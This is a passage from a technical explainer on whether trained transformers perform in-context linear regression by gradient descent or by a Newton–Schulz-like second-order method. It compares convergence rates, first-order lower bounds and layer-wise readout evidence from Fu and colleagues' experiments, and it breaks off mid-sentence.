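# Do transformers solve in-context regression by gradient descent or by a Newton-like method? The evidence from layer-by-layer convergence rates

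## The regression task, the algorithms compared and the question

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to carry out a new task from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a large language model given a few English sentences with their French translations will often translate the next one. The computation behind this is easier to study in linear regression than in ordinary language, because linear regression has a formula for the right answer and a short list of procedures that might produce it. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on prompts made only of numerical examples. The models predicted the values of linear functions absent from their training about as well as least squares, the optimal estimator for the problem.

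Several groups then proposed that the layers of such a model carry out gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method for reducing an error. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that the layers instead carry out a much faster kind of algorithm, related to Newton's method. Their main evidence is how quickly predictions improve from layer to layer.

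### Transformer layers and hidden states

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each item (token) of the input. The vector at a given position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. Each layer changes the hidden states in two stages. The first stage is attention, which moves information between positions. With a single attention "head", the hidden state h at position t becomes

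hₜ ← hₜ + ∑ⱼ σ(Qhₜ · Khⱼ) Vhⱼ

where training sets the matrices Q, K and V, and the sum runs over the positions j up to and including t. The dot product scores how relevant position j is to position t. The function σ is usually the softmax, which converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In the second stage a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final hidden state into the model's output.

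Much of the theory studies linear attention, which drops the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights. This makes the analysis easier because each layer then consists only of multiplications and additions. With or without the softmax, each layer adds a correction to the hidden state it receives, much as each step of an iterative algorithm adds a correction to the current estimate.

### The task and its exact solution

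In the version of in-context linear regression that Fu and colleagues use, every prompt has its own hidden weight vector w, with d entries drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The inputs x₁, x₂, … come from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and each label is yᵢ = w·xᵢ, with no noise in most of their experiments. The prompt lists the examples in order, x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ, and then a new input xₜ₊₁ whose label the model must predict. Since w changes with every prompt, memorising any particular w doesn't help the model.

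The main model uses the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 8 attention heads per layer. It was trained from random weights on problems with d = 20 and up to 40 examples, and it makes a prediction after every example. In most experiments Σ is the identity matrix, so the inputs vary equally in all directions. Other choices of Σ stretch the inputs along some directions and make the problem ill-conditioned, which slows some algorithms far more than others.

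To write down the exact solution, stack the example inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The Gram matrix S = XᵀX collects the inner products between the columns of X. The least-squares solution is

ŵ = S⁺Xᵀy

where S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S, equal to the ordinary inverse whenever S has one. Once the prompt holds at least d examples and the labels carry no noise, ŵ equals the hidden w exactly (with probability one). With fewer examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data and the formula selects the shortest. For a w drawn from a standard Gaussian, the shortest vector also gives the lowest expected squared error on a new input. Any network that trains well on this task must therefore end up close to least squares, whatever route it takes, and agreement at the output cannot tell one route from another.

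### Gradient descent and the Newton–Schulz iteration

Gradient descent (GD) starts from w₀ = 0 and repeats

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Swₖ − Xᵀy)

The bracket is the gradient of the squared error ½‖y − Xw‖², and η is the step size. Each step computes how far the current predictions are from the labels, then moves the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the error most steeply. This requires multiplying a vector by S once. The conjugate gradient method, a third algorithm in the comparison, also multiplies by S once per step, but it chooses its directions so that a new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones.

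The Newton–Schulz iteration leaves the weights aside at first and builds up an approximation M to the inverse of S:

M₀ = αS, Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, wₖ = MₖXᵀy

For example, suppose S is the number 4, so the target is 0.25, and M starts at 0.1. The update gives 0.16, then about 0.218, then about 0.246. It finds the reciprocal using only multiplication and subtraction, and it inverts matrices in the same way. The starting constant α must be positive and smaller than 2/λ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) state this strict inequality. Fu and colleagues instead give α = 2/λ², which would not work in exact arithmetic because the estimate along the leading eigenvector would drop to zero after one step and stay there.

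GD updates a vector of d numbers and uses the labels at every step. Newton–Schulz updates a d × d matrix M that depends only on the inputs, and it uses the labels only when M multiplies Xᵀy. With d = 20 and S already computed, a GD step takes about 400 multiplications, while a Newton–Schulz step takes about 16,000 because it involves two matrix products. But Newton–Schulz needs far fewer steps, since their number grows only with the logarithm of the condition number κ (the largest eigenvalue of S divided by its smallest), while for GD it grows in proportion to κ.

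### Newton's method and Newton's iteration

The word "Newton" invites a misunderstanding here. In optimisation, Newton's method minimises a function f by the update

w ← w − H⁻¹∇f(w)

where ∇f is the gradient and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For least squares the gradient is Sw − Xᵀy and the Hessian is S. Putting these in gives w − S⁻¹(Sw − Xᵀy) = S⁻¹Xᵀy, which is the least-squares solution, reached in one step from any starting point. Newton's method for optimisation thus has no sequence of intermediate predictions to set beside the layers of a transformer. All the difficulty sits inside the inverse.

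Newton–Schulz is a way to compute that inverse, named after Newton's older procedure for finding the root of an equation. In one dimension, the reciprocal of s is the root of 1/m − s = 0, and Newton's root-finding step for this equation is m ← 2m − sm². The update above is the matrix version. Giannou and colleagues make the same distinction, using "Newton's iteration" for matrix inversion and "Newton's method" for optimisation. Fu and colleagues use "Iterative Newton" for what the numerical literature also calls Newton–Schulz.

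Suppose each transformer layer could multiply the gradient by its own fixed matrix, stored in the weights. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that Newton's method on a given prompt would require this matrix to be proportional to the inverse of that prompt's S. Every prompt has a different S, so no fixed matrix works for all of them. The weights can store an average correction, suited to the covariance Σ if Σ stays the same throughout training, but the network has to compute any inverse fitted to an individual prompt during the forward pass, the single run from input to output.

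### One layer as one iteration

The idea that a layer performs an iteration comes in its simplest form from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They place each input and its label in a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the new input in a last token (x, 0) with an empty slot for the label. One GD step from zero weights produces a weight vector proportional to the sum of the yᵢxᵢ. Its prediction for x is therefore proportional to

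∑ᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

This has the form of linear attention. The dot product xᵢ · x is the score between an example and the new input, and yᵢ is the value that the score multiplies, so with suitable matrices Q, K and V, one layer of linear attention reproduces one step of gradient descent exactly.

The network's weights are fixed while it processes a prompt, so it takes further GD steps by changing the data. Each layer writes a prediction for x and subtracts from each example's label the part that the current rule explains. In the next layer, a fresh GD step on these leftover labels equals the second GD step on the original ones. The layers' contributions add up in the label slot of the last token, which after K layers holds the prediction of K steps of GD, with a minus sign.

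Von Oswald and colleagues also checked whether training leads to such weights. They trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten examples in ten dimensions, then compared it with one GD step at a tuned step size on 10,000 new problems. The predictions agreed almost perfectly. After a correction of scale, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones did not reduce accuracy. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024) later proved the one-layer case in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. With more layers, the predictions no longer agreed as closely, because the trained models generally did better than the same number of plain GD steps.

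The construction also depends on linear attention and on tokens that already pair each input with its label, and the models of Garg and Fu have neither. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a version of the construction only as a theoretical baseline and warns against using it to explain what practical transformers do.

Constructions cannot settle the question, because they exist for both GD and Newton-like methods. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer layer can also carry out one Newton–Schulz iteration. The evidence has to come from trained models, where convergence rates can help distinguish the algorithms. GD, conjugate gradient and Newton–Schulz all converge to the least-squares solution, but at very different speeds. If every layer performs the same small number of iterations of some algorithm, the error after each layer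 should follow that algorithm's error curve. If a 12-layer model reached by its middle layers an accuracy that takes GD hundreds of steps, it could hardly be running plain GD at one step per layer.

The inference assumes that a prediction can be read out from the hidden states of the middle layers, and that successive layers do comparable work. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes transformers that, in some training runs, mainly computed the least-squares formula directly. They obtained the necessary division from layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each hidden state by its own spread. The models were tiny and the match was incomplete, but the layers of such a network would be stages of one calculation, so counting them as iterations would mean little. Even where both assumptions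 hold, a convergence rate narrows the answer only to a family of algorithms. Fu and colleagues accept this and claim only that their transformers approximate "some second-order method".

The question is still open. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (September 2026) lists both the preconditioned-gradient and the Newton-type accounts without choosing between them. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) extracted an update rule from a trained linear-attention model and proved that it converges at second order, which favours the Newton-type account. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a softmax model on systems of 15 equations in 15 unknowns. Its predictions improved with depth, but its errors did not match those of gradient descent or conjugate gradient after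 the same number of iterations, and its weights suggested a procedure that was new to the researchers.

The question matters beyond regression because it concerns whether ordinary training can put an optimisation procedure inside a network, and whether outsiders can tell which one. Von Oswald and colleagues called their trained models "mesa-optimizers", a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for learned models that themselves run an optimisation. Regression is one of the few settings where researchers can test such a claim against exact mathematics, and if experts confuse two well-understood algorithms even there, similar claims about larger systems deserve caution. The models tested are also considerably different from those systems. A critique on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objects that von Oswald and colleagues studied small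 models, usually of one layer, on toy problems, and did not set out to explain language models such as GPT. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expect their results to cover only a limited part of a complex process, and they offer the extension to language models as a hypothesis.

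## How many iterations each algorithm needs

The eigenvectors of S are perpendicular directions in weight space, and multiplying by S scales each one by its eigenvalue λ. Under both GD and Newton–Schulz, the error relative to the least-squares solution ŵ therefore shrinks independently along each eigenvector, at a speed that depends on λ. If the prompt holds fewer than d examples, some eigenvalues are zero, but neither Xᵀy nor ŵ has any component in those directions. The λmin that sets the overall speed and appears in κ = λmax/λmin is then the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

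### Gradient descent

Because Xᵀy = Sŵ, the GD update implies

ŵ − wₖ₊₁ = (I − ηS)(ŵ − wₖ)

Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. GD starts from zero weights, where the error is the whole of ŵ, so the fraction that remains after k steps is

(1 − ηλ)ᵏ

The step size η has to stay below 2/λmax, or the factor for the largest eigenvalue falls below −1 and the error grows. With the common choice η = 1/λmax, GD removes the error along the top eigenvector in one step. Along the bottom eigenvector the factor is 1 − 1/κ, which is close to 1 on an ill-conditioned problem. Since ln(1 − 1/κ) ≈ −1/κ, GD needs about κ ln(1/ε) steps to reduce the error along this eigenvector to a fraction ε of its initial value.

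If λmax = 1 and κ = 100, then λmin = 0.01. With η = 1, the fraction of the error remaining in the slowest direction after k steps is 0.99ᵏ, which first drops below 10⁻³ at k = 688. The best fixed step size is larger, η = 2/(λmax + λmin). It shrinks the errors in the top and bottom directions by the same factor, (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), at each step and needs 346 steps. For κ = 10,000, the two counts rise to 69,075 and 34,539. These step counts, like those below, are calculated from the formulas and rounded up.

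In numerical analysis, an error converges linearly if it shrinks by a constant factor per step. GD with a fixed step size does this on a single prompt, although Fu and colleagues call it "sublinear" when they plot its error against the transformer's. The average error over many prompts can still fall sublinearly, because λmin varies between prompts and the slowest prompts eventually account for most of the remaining error.

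### Why Newton–Schulz is faster

For Newton–Schulz, the useful quantity is the residual R = I − MS, which is zero when M is the inverse of S. Putting the update M ← 2M − MSM into it gives

I − (2M − MSM)S = I − 2MS + MSMS = (I − MS)²

Each iteration squares the residual, so after k iterations it is Rₖ = R₀^(2ᵏ). The weights are wₖ = MₖXᵀy = MₖSŵ, so their error is Rₖŵ.

Now start from M₀ = αI, a multiple of the identity matrix. Then R₀ = I − αS, and the error after k iterations is

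ŵ − wₖ = (I − αS)^(2ᵏ) ŵ

This is the GD error formula with step size α and 2ᵏ steps. **From this start, k Newton–Schulz iterations produce exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent.** The starting point is one GD step, and each iteration doubles the number of steps, so ten iterations match 1,024 steps, just as squaring a number ten times gives its 1,024th power.

The step counts follow directly. In the example with κ = 100 and α = 1, GD needed 688 steps, and the first power of two above 688 is 2¹⁰, so Newton–Schulz needs 10 iterations. For κ = 10,000 it needs 17. In general the count is about

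log₂ κ + log₂ ln(1/ε)

Tuning α as carefully as the best GD step saves only one iteration, since it only halves the equivalent number of GD steps.

The two terms correspond to two phases. At first M is far too small in the slowest direction, so the term MSM hardly matters there and each iteration roughly doubles M in that direction. This phase takes about log₂ κ iterations, and the error falls slowly. With κ = 100, the slowest direction still keeps 85% of its error after four iterations and 53% after six. After that, squaring the error at each iteration shrinks it quickly, to 7.6% after eight iterations, 0.6% after nine and 0.003% after ten. The convergence is superlinear because the error shrinks by a larger factor at each iteration. Tightening the target from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ takes only one more iteration, whereas GD needs about twice as many steps, 1,375 instead of 688.

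Because of this equivalence, a single intermediate prediction cannot show whether a network ran Newton–Schulz from αI or many steps of GD. The methods differ only in how the equivalent number of GD steps grows from layer to layer, which is by addition for GD and by multiplication for Newton–Schulz. If a layer performed three Newton–Schulz iterations, roughly the number Fu and colleagues infer for each middle layer of their model, it would multiply the equivalent number of GD steps by eight.

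### The effect of the starting matrix

Fu and colleagues start their iteration from M₀ = αS instead. The residual in a direction with eigenvalue λ is then 1 − αλ² at the outset, and after k iterations it is

(1 − αλ²)^(2ᵏ)

The eigenvalues now enter squared, as if the problem had condition number κ² rather than κ. The count becomes about

2 log₂ κ + log₂ ln(1/ε)

With α = 1/λmax², half the limit of 2/λmax², the example needs 17 iterations for κ = 100 and 30 for κ = 10,000.

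The iteration converges slowly from αS in the directions where λ is small. The factor 1 − αλ² equals (1 − √α λ)(1 + √α λ), which is the effect of one GD step of size √α followed by one of size −√α. Half of the equivalent GD steps therefore move up the gradient and undo most of the progress in those directions. When κ = 100, twelve iterations from αS leave about 66% of the error in the slowest direction, while twelve from αI leave almost none.

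Starting from M = αS is slow, but it is safe when S is singular. In a direction where S has eigenvalue zero, the update reduces to M ← 2M. If M starts as αI, it doubles in that direction at every iteration and is about a million times its starting size after twenty. This growth doesn't affect the predictions in exact arithmetic, because Xᵀy has no component in that direction, but it might when there are rounding errors. If M starts as αS, it is zero in that direction and stays zero, so it converges to the pseudo-inverse.

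With either starting matrix, the number of iterations grows as log κ + log log(1/ε), which is a second-order rate. The usual notation omits the factor of two between the two counts, but the difference between 10 and 17 iterations matters in a twelve-layer model. A claim that a layer performs a certain number of "Newton iterations" therefore also depends on the starting matrix, and a trained network could have learned a better one than αI or αS.

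### The limit for methods that use only gradients

Plain GD with a fixed step is a weak representative of gradient methods. To find out how fast any of them could be, consider what k gradients make available. Each gradient Sw − Xᵀy involves one multiplication by S, so a method that starts from zero weights can reach only combinations of

Xᵀy, SXᵀy, S²Xᵀy, …, Sᵏ⁻¹Xᵀy

For any choice of step sizes, and even for methods that add momentum or reuse earlier gradients, the error after k steps has the form q(S)ŵ, where q is a polynomial of degree at most k with q(0) = 1. For GD with a fixed step η, q(λ) = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ. The best possible method is the one whose q has the smallest maximum absolute value between λmin and λmax.

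The solution is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial. The Chebyshev polynomial Tₖ, defined by Tₖ(cos θ) = cos kθ, swings back and forth between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and touches those limits k + 1 times. Suppose that some other q stayed strictly smaller throughout. Its difference from the rescaled Tₖ would then have k zeros between λmin and λmax, one between each pair of neighbouring peaks, and another zero at the origin, where both equal 1. A non-zero polynomial of degree k cannot have k + 1 zeros, so no such q exists. The smallest achievable worst-case error is

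1/Tₖ((κ + 1)/(κ − 1)) ≈ 2((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ

Solving for k gives a minimum of about ½√κ ln(2/ε) steps, which is 38 for κ = 100 and 381 for κ = 10,000. Fu and colleagues cite Nemirovski and Yudin (1983) for bounds of this kind, and Arjevani and colleagues (2016) for such bounds on quadratic problems such as least squares.

GD can reach this limit if its step size varies. Setting the successive values of 1/η to the roots of the optimal polynomial reduces the number of steps for κ = 100 from 346 to 38. A transformer has separate weights in every layer and could in principle store such a schedule, provided that S has a similar range of eigenvalues in all prompts. The fair comparison for the second-order hypothesis is therefore a gradient method whose step count scales with √κ. Lutz and colleagues make this comparison in their work on linear attention, contrasting √κ for gradient-based accounts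 with log κ for second-order rules. Even with the best schedule, about 18% of the error can remain after twelve steps when κ = 100.

Newton–Schulz escapes the bound because it multiplies matrices by matrices, which doubles the highest power of S at each iteration. For example, two iterations from αS give

M₂ = 4αS − 6α²S³ + 4α³S⁵ − α⁴S⁷

Fu and colleagues give different coefficients, which do not follow from the update, but their powers of S are correct, and their argument depends only on the powers. After k Newton–Schulz iterations, the highest power of S is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, compared with k − 1 after k gradient steps. Both methods use the same information about the problem, S and Xᵀy, but Newton–Schulz reaches high powers of S in fewer iterations.

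The lower bound has an exception in small dimensions. If S has only 20 eigenvalues, a polynomial of degree 20 can be zero at all of them, so a gradient method can finish in 20 steps however large κ is. The figures of 38 and 381 are therefore too high for the main experiments of Fu and colleagues, where d = 20. The bound still applies to fewer than 20 steps. On some 20-dimensional problems with κ = 100, every first-order method has at least 4.4% of its error left after 19 steps.

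### Conjugate gradient, BFGS and L-BFGS

Conjugate gradient finds the best polynomial for each problem without knowing the eigenvalues. At each step it takes the negative gradient, subtracts multiples of the earlier directions so that the new direction p satisfies pᵀSp′ = 0 for every earlier direction p′, and moves to the minimum along p. After k steps it has reached the lowest squared error on the examples that any combination of Xᵀy, …, Sᵏ⁻¹Xᵀy can give, so no first-order method can do better by this measure. The Chebyshev formula gives an upper bound on its error, but the actual error is often much lower. When the eigenvalues fall into a few tight groups, conjugate gradient needs only about one step per group to remove most of the error, and in exact arithmetic it finishes within d steps.

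BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates the inverse Hessian from gradients alone. After each step, it compares the change in the weights, s, with the change in the gradient, g. For least squares, g = Ss, where S is the Hessian, so multiplying g by the true inverse Hessian gives s. BFGS updates its estimate B so that Bg = s as well, then takes the next step in the direction of −B times the gradient. L-BFGS, the limited-memory version, keeps only the last few pairs of s and g and rebuilds its estimate from them at each step. This saves memory in large problems but discards older information about the curvature.

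Fu and colleagues class BFGS as superlinearly convergent. They report that their transformer's layers converge about as fast as BFGS but faster than L-BFGS and conjugate gradient. This is odd for least squares, because if BFGS starts from zero weights with B a multiple of the identity, each step adds only one new power of S. Its squared error on the examples therefore can't be lower than conjugate gradient's after the same number of steps. If each step also goes to the exact minimum along its direction, the two methods produce identical weights. Any gap between them in the experiments must come from the line search, the starting point, rounding or the way Fu and colleagues match steps to layers, which is by the similarity of their prediction errors. Converging as fast as BFGS is thus weak evidence for a second-order rate, and the comparison with conjugate gradient is stronger evidence.

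The calculated counts for an error of 10⁻³, with λmax = 1, are as follows.

| Algorithm | κ = 100 | κ = 10,000 | Growth with κ |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GD, step 1/λmax | 688 | 69,075 | κ |
| GD, best fixed step | 346 | 34,539 | κ |
| Conjugate gradient, upper bound (at most d in exact arithmetic) | 38 | 381 | √κ |
| Newton–Schulz from αI | 10 | 17 | log₂ κ |
| Newton–Schulz from αS | 17 | 30 | 2 log₂ κ |

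For GD and Newton–Schulz, the table uses the error of the weights in the direction that converges most slowly. The conjugate gradient bound applies to an overall error that counts each direction in proportion to its eigenvalue.

GD can reach a low prediction error on new inputs in fewer iterations than either of its table entries suggests, because inputs vary little along the directions in which it converges slowly. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in half of the directions and 0.01 in the other half. A method that gets the first half of the weights exactly right and sets the rest to zero has a mean squared prediction error of only 1% of the label variance. A small prediction error on ill-conditioned data is therefore evidence that a network has solved for the slow directions only if the error is well below the share of the label variance that those directions contribute.

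### The cost of an iteration

These counts leave out the work per iteration. A Newton–Schulz iteration takes about 2d times as many multiplications as a GD step, or 40 times as many for d = 20. In the example with κ = 100, GD with step 1/λmax takes about 275,000 multiplications in total, and Newton–Schulz from αI takes about 160,000. Conjugate gradient needs at most 20 steps when d = 20, or roughly 8,000 multiplications plus some vector arithmetic. Gaussian elimination would solve the same system in about 3,000 multiplications.

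Newton–Schulz is a wasteful way to solve one small regression problem on an ordinary computer, because it computes a full inverse. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (Sobczyk, Gottardo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a full inverse is redundant when the task is only to solve a linear system. But Newton–Schulz uses a short sequence of large operations, each of which parallel hardware handles well. A transformer similarly has few layers but processes all tokens at once in each of them. If a layer can spread a matrix product over the tokens, the number of iterations matters more than the amount of arithmetic, which makes a second-order method like Newton–Schulz more attractive.

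### Limited numerical precision

The derivations above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result, with a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in half precision. Newton–Schulz is sensitive to this on ill-conditioned problems because M grows as large as 1/λmin. The rounding error in the product MS is of order uκ, where u is the relative rounding error. If uκ approaches 1, the computed residual can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and the squaring in each iteration then makes it larger. A residual of −1.1 exceeds 400 after six iterations.

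Sobczyk and colleagues prove a guarantee for Newton–Schulz on the triangular matrices that arise inside some linear-attention language models. It requires

u ≤ 1/(40 nᶜ κ²)

where n is the size of the matrix and c is a constant greater than 1. Even without the factor nᶜ, this asks for u below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ when κ = 100, which rules out half precision, and below 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ when κ = 10,000, which rules out single precision too. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the iteration may well work beyond it. Under the guarantee, the relative error that rounding adds to the inverse is proportional to uκ, up to a power of n. On that scaling, single precision with κ = 10,000 would leave about three correct digits and half precision none.

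On well-conditioned matrices, the method works with much less precision. Sobczyk and colleagues tested it on half-precision inputs, accumulating the matrix products in single precision, and obtained three to four correct digits on average. They also used Newton–Schulz in single precision for the 64 × 64 inversions inside three Qwen language models and varied the number of iterations. Stopping after six iterations instead of twelve lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 3.8 to 16.6 percentage points. Running fourteen gave no noticeable improvement over twelve.

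A different inversion formula in the same study reduced one model's MMLU accuracy from 76.1% to 0.2%. In exact arithmetic, that formula generates the same matrices as Newton–Schulz started from the identity. But it repeatedly squares a stored matrix, whose entries can become enormous, without comparing the result with the original matrix. Newton–Schulz recomputes I − MS from S at every iteration, so it can correct small errors left by earlier ones. A trained network whose layers carried out the update only approximately would also be able to correct earlier errors, as long as they stayed small enough to keep the residual between −1 and 1.

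## How prediction error falls across the layers of a trained transformer

An iterative algorithm has an estimate after every step, but a transformer outputs a prediction only after its last layer. To compare the two, researchers need a way to get predictions from the earlier layers. Fu, Chen and colleagues introduced the method that produced the main evidence in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (2023), an earlier version of their paper on second-order convergence rates.

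### A prediction from every layer

The main model has about 9.5 million weights and uses causal softmax attention. It predicts the label of xₜ₊₁ at the position of xₜ₊₁, before the label appears, so one prompt yields 40 regression problems, one for each number of examples from 1 to 40.

A linear readout turns the last layer's hidden state h into the prediction u·h + v. Training fits u and v together with the rest of the network, so this readout suits the last layer but may be useless at layer 5, where the same information could lie in different directions. Fu and colleagues therefore froze all the other weights and fitted a new u and v for each layer on the same regression task, which gave twelve predictions for each problem, one per layer.

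The new readouts cannot solve the regression on their own. The label is the product of the current input x and the hidden w, which the network has to infer from the examples. But a readout is linear, so it cannot multiply one part of a hidden state by another, and its u and v are the same for all prompts. If a readout predicts well, the layers below it must have done most of the computation.

### The shape of the curve

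With identity covariance, the prediction error hardly changes over layers 1 and 2. It falls superlinearly from layer 3 to layer 8, then levels off near the least-squares error.

Fu and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare each layer's errors over a prompt with those of the standard algorithms. After 20 iterations, Newton–Schulz is close to least squares unless the number of examples is near 20, so the similarity between a layer's errors and those of Newton–Schulz at that point is a rough measure of how close the layer is to least squares. The table gives this similarity for the main model and for a variant with one attention head per layer.

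| Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight heads | 0.511 | 0.652 | 0.751 | 0.842 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| One head | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.626 | 0.685 | 0.924 | 0.979 | 0.992 |

The scores start near 0.5 because least squares also makes errors on short prompts. With t < 20 examples, least squares recovers only t of the 20 components of w, and its expected squared error is 1 − t/20 of the label variance. A model that always predicted zero would share these errors, so its similarity to least squares would be about 0.49. Layers 1 and 2 score barely higher. Their predictions also imply weight vectors almost uncorrelated with those of any algorithm in the comparison, while at layer 3 the correlation with two Newton–Schulz iterations is already 0.87.

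The prompt format probably explains part of this slow start. Each example's input and label sit at different positions, and the network has to pair them before it can weight labels by the similarity of their inputs. The first two layers may be doing this pairing, which a readout of the prediction would not detect.

Fu and colleagues attribute the plateau to training, which does little to reduce an error that is already tiny. Cutting the relative squared error from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the training loss by less than a thousandth of the label variance. Newton–Schulz would not level off there. If 10% of the error in some direction remained after layer 8, three more iterations in layer 9 would reduce that fraction to 10⁻⁸. The last four layers evidently do not continue the iteration at that pace, so they provide no evidence about its rate.

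### Other models and tasks

The one-head model follows a similar course more slowly. It scores 0.924 at layer 8, a level the eight-head model passes between layers 5 and 7, and catches up only at the end. Fu and colleagues conclude that one head per layer is enough to learn the method. But the pace evidently depends on the architecture, so their estimate of about three Newton–Schulz iterations per middle layer applies to one model, not to transformers in general. A 24-layer model with eight heads per layer also converged superlinearly.

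The error still fell superlinearly when the labels had added noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. This is a mild test, because the noise increases the labels' variance of 20 by only 0.05%. With noise, the best predictor is ridge regression, which replaces S with S + λI. Here the optimal λ is σ² = 0.01, which is too small to matter much except when the number of examples is close to 20 and S has eigenvalues of about 0.01. Newton–Schulz applied to S + λI converges at the same kind of rate as before.

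Models with 32 or 64 numbers per hidden state managed the task, while narrower ones failed. A failure below 20 would be weaker evidence about the algorithm than the success at 32, since the hidden state would have no room even for a 20-dimensional input. Fu and colleagues prove that transformers can run Newton–Schulz using a construction in which each hidden state stores x and Mx side by side, which takes 40 numbers when d = 20. The 32-wide model cannot be using that layout, but it could still be running a second-order method that overwrites the inputs instead of keeping a transformed copy beside them.

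Fu and colleagues then changed the task by generating the labels with a small two-layer neural network. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the transformer's error again fell superlinearly. With tanh units, it made little progress over the first five layers and then improved quickly. A two-layer network has no single matrix S whose inverse gives the answer, so Newton–Schulz as described here does not solve the problem, yet the curve has a similar shape. This complicates the interpretation of the linear case, because trained transformers might tend to produce such curves on many tasks, whatever they compute. Fu and colleagues point out that language models also improve their predictions from layer to layer.

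### The LSTM control

For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a ten-layer long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 5.3 million weights. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. A readout fitted to the first layer predicted as well as the full network. The full network's error was about the same as that of Newton–Schulz after five iterations, when Newton–Schulz is still far from converging. In preliminary experiments, larger LSTMs gave similar results.

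The LSTM's errors resembled those of online gradient descent, which updates the weights using only the newest example:

w ← w − (w·x − y)x / ‖x‖²

With this step size, the new weights fit the latest example exactly but may fit earlier ones less well. The LSTM's error similarity was 0.954 with online gradient descent and 0.920 with Newton–Schulz, while the transformer's was 0.806 and 0.991. Fu and colleagues also reused an example from the prompt as the test input. The LSTM did better on recent examples than on old ones, whereas five iterations of Newton–Schulz were equally accurate on both.

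The LSTM control shows that fitting a separate readout to each layer does not by itself produce an improving curve. It is weaker evidence that LSTMs cannot run iterative algorithms. An LSTM updates its state at every position, so even its first layer performs dozens of updates in sequence. An iterative method could therefore run along the prompt instead of through the layers, as online gradient descent does. The similarity score of 0.920 between the errors of an LSTM and Newton–Schulz also shows that two quite different procedures can make similar errors.

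### What a readout can miss

A fitted readout shows what a linear map can recover from a hidden state, which may differ from what the later layers use. In the Newton–Schulz construction, for example, the labels stay unused at their own positions while the layers refine M, and the position of the new input holds only x and Mx. A readout there could do no better than predict zero, however accurate M had become. The error would drop only in the last five layers, which combine M with the labels. The trained model's gradual improvement therefore does not match the construction, even if its rate does.

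A readout can also make a network's algorithm look faster than it is. Suppose each layer performs one step of plain GD and leaves its prediction in a separate direction of the hidden state. The readout at layer k can then combine the predictions of steps 0 to k. In the notation of error polynomials, it can form

c₀ + c₁(1 − ηλ) + … + cₖ(1 − ηλ)ᵏ

where the coefficients add up to one. This covers every polynomial q of degree at most k with q(0) = 1, including the optimal Chebyshev polynomial. If the prompts have similar ranges of eigenvalues, a fixed readout could thus turn GD, whose step count grows with κ, into a method whose step count grows with √κ. It could not beat the first-order bound, which is another reason to use that bound, and not plain GD, as the rival to a second-order method.

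To find out which method the network uses, researchers would have to intervene, for example by altering the prediction stored at layer 5 and seeing what happens to it in layer 6. Under GD, each new estimate builds on the last one, so the change should carry over. Under Newton–Schulz, each new estimate comes from M, so a change to the prediction alone should disappear in the next estimate.

### Inferring a rate from six layers

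Superlinear convergence is defined for an infinite sequence of errors, in which the ratio of each error to the previous one tends to zero. The falling part of the curve covers six layers, from 3 to 8, which gives five ratios. These can show that convergence speeds up over those layers, but several kinds of method speed up in this way.

Gradient descent can converge faster from layer to layer if its step size changes between layers. On a problem with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and equal initial errors along the three eigenvectors, step sizes of 1, 2 and 4 reduce the average squared error from 100% to 27%, then to 4.7%, then to zero. Each step reduces the error by a larger factor than the one before, although the method uses only gradients. On prompts whose eigenvalues vary, a fixed schedule like this would not reach zero, but it could still produce an error curve that bends downwards.

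The level of the error is therefore better evidence than the bend. When κ = 25, a typical value for S with 40 examples under identity covariance, the first-order bound puts the worst-case error after six steps at 17% or more, or 3% when squared. A much lower error in the worst direction after six layers would rule out one gradient step per layer, but not several multiplications by S per layer.

### Why gradient descent looks sublinear

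Averaging explains why GD, which converges linearly on a single prompt, looks sublinear in the plots of Fu and colleagues. For identity covariance and at least 20 examples, the expected squared prediction error after k steps, relative to its starting value, is the average of

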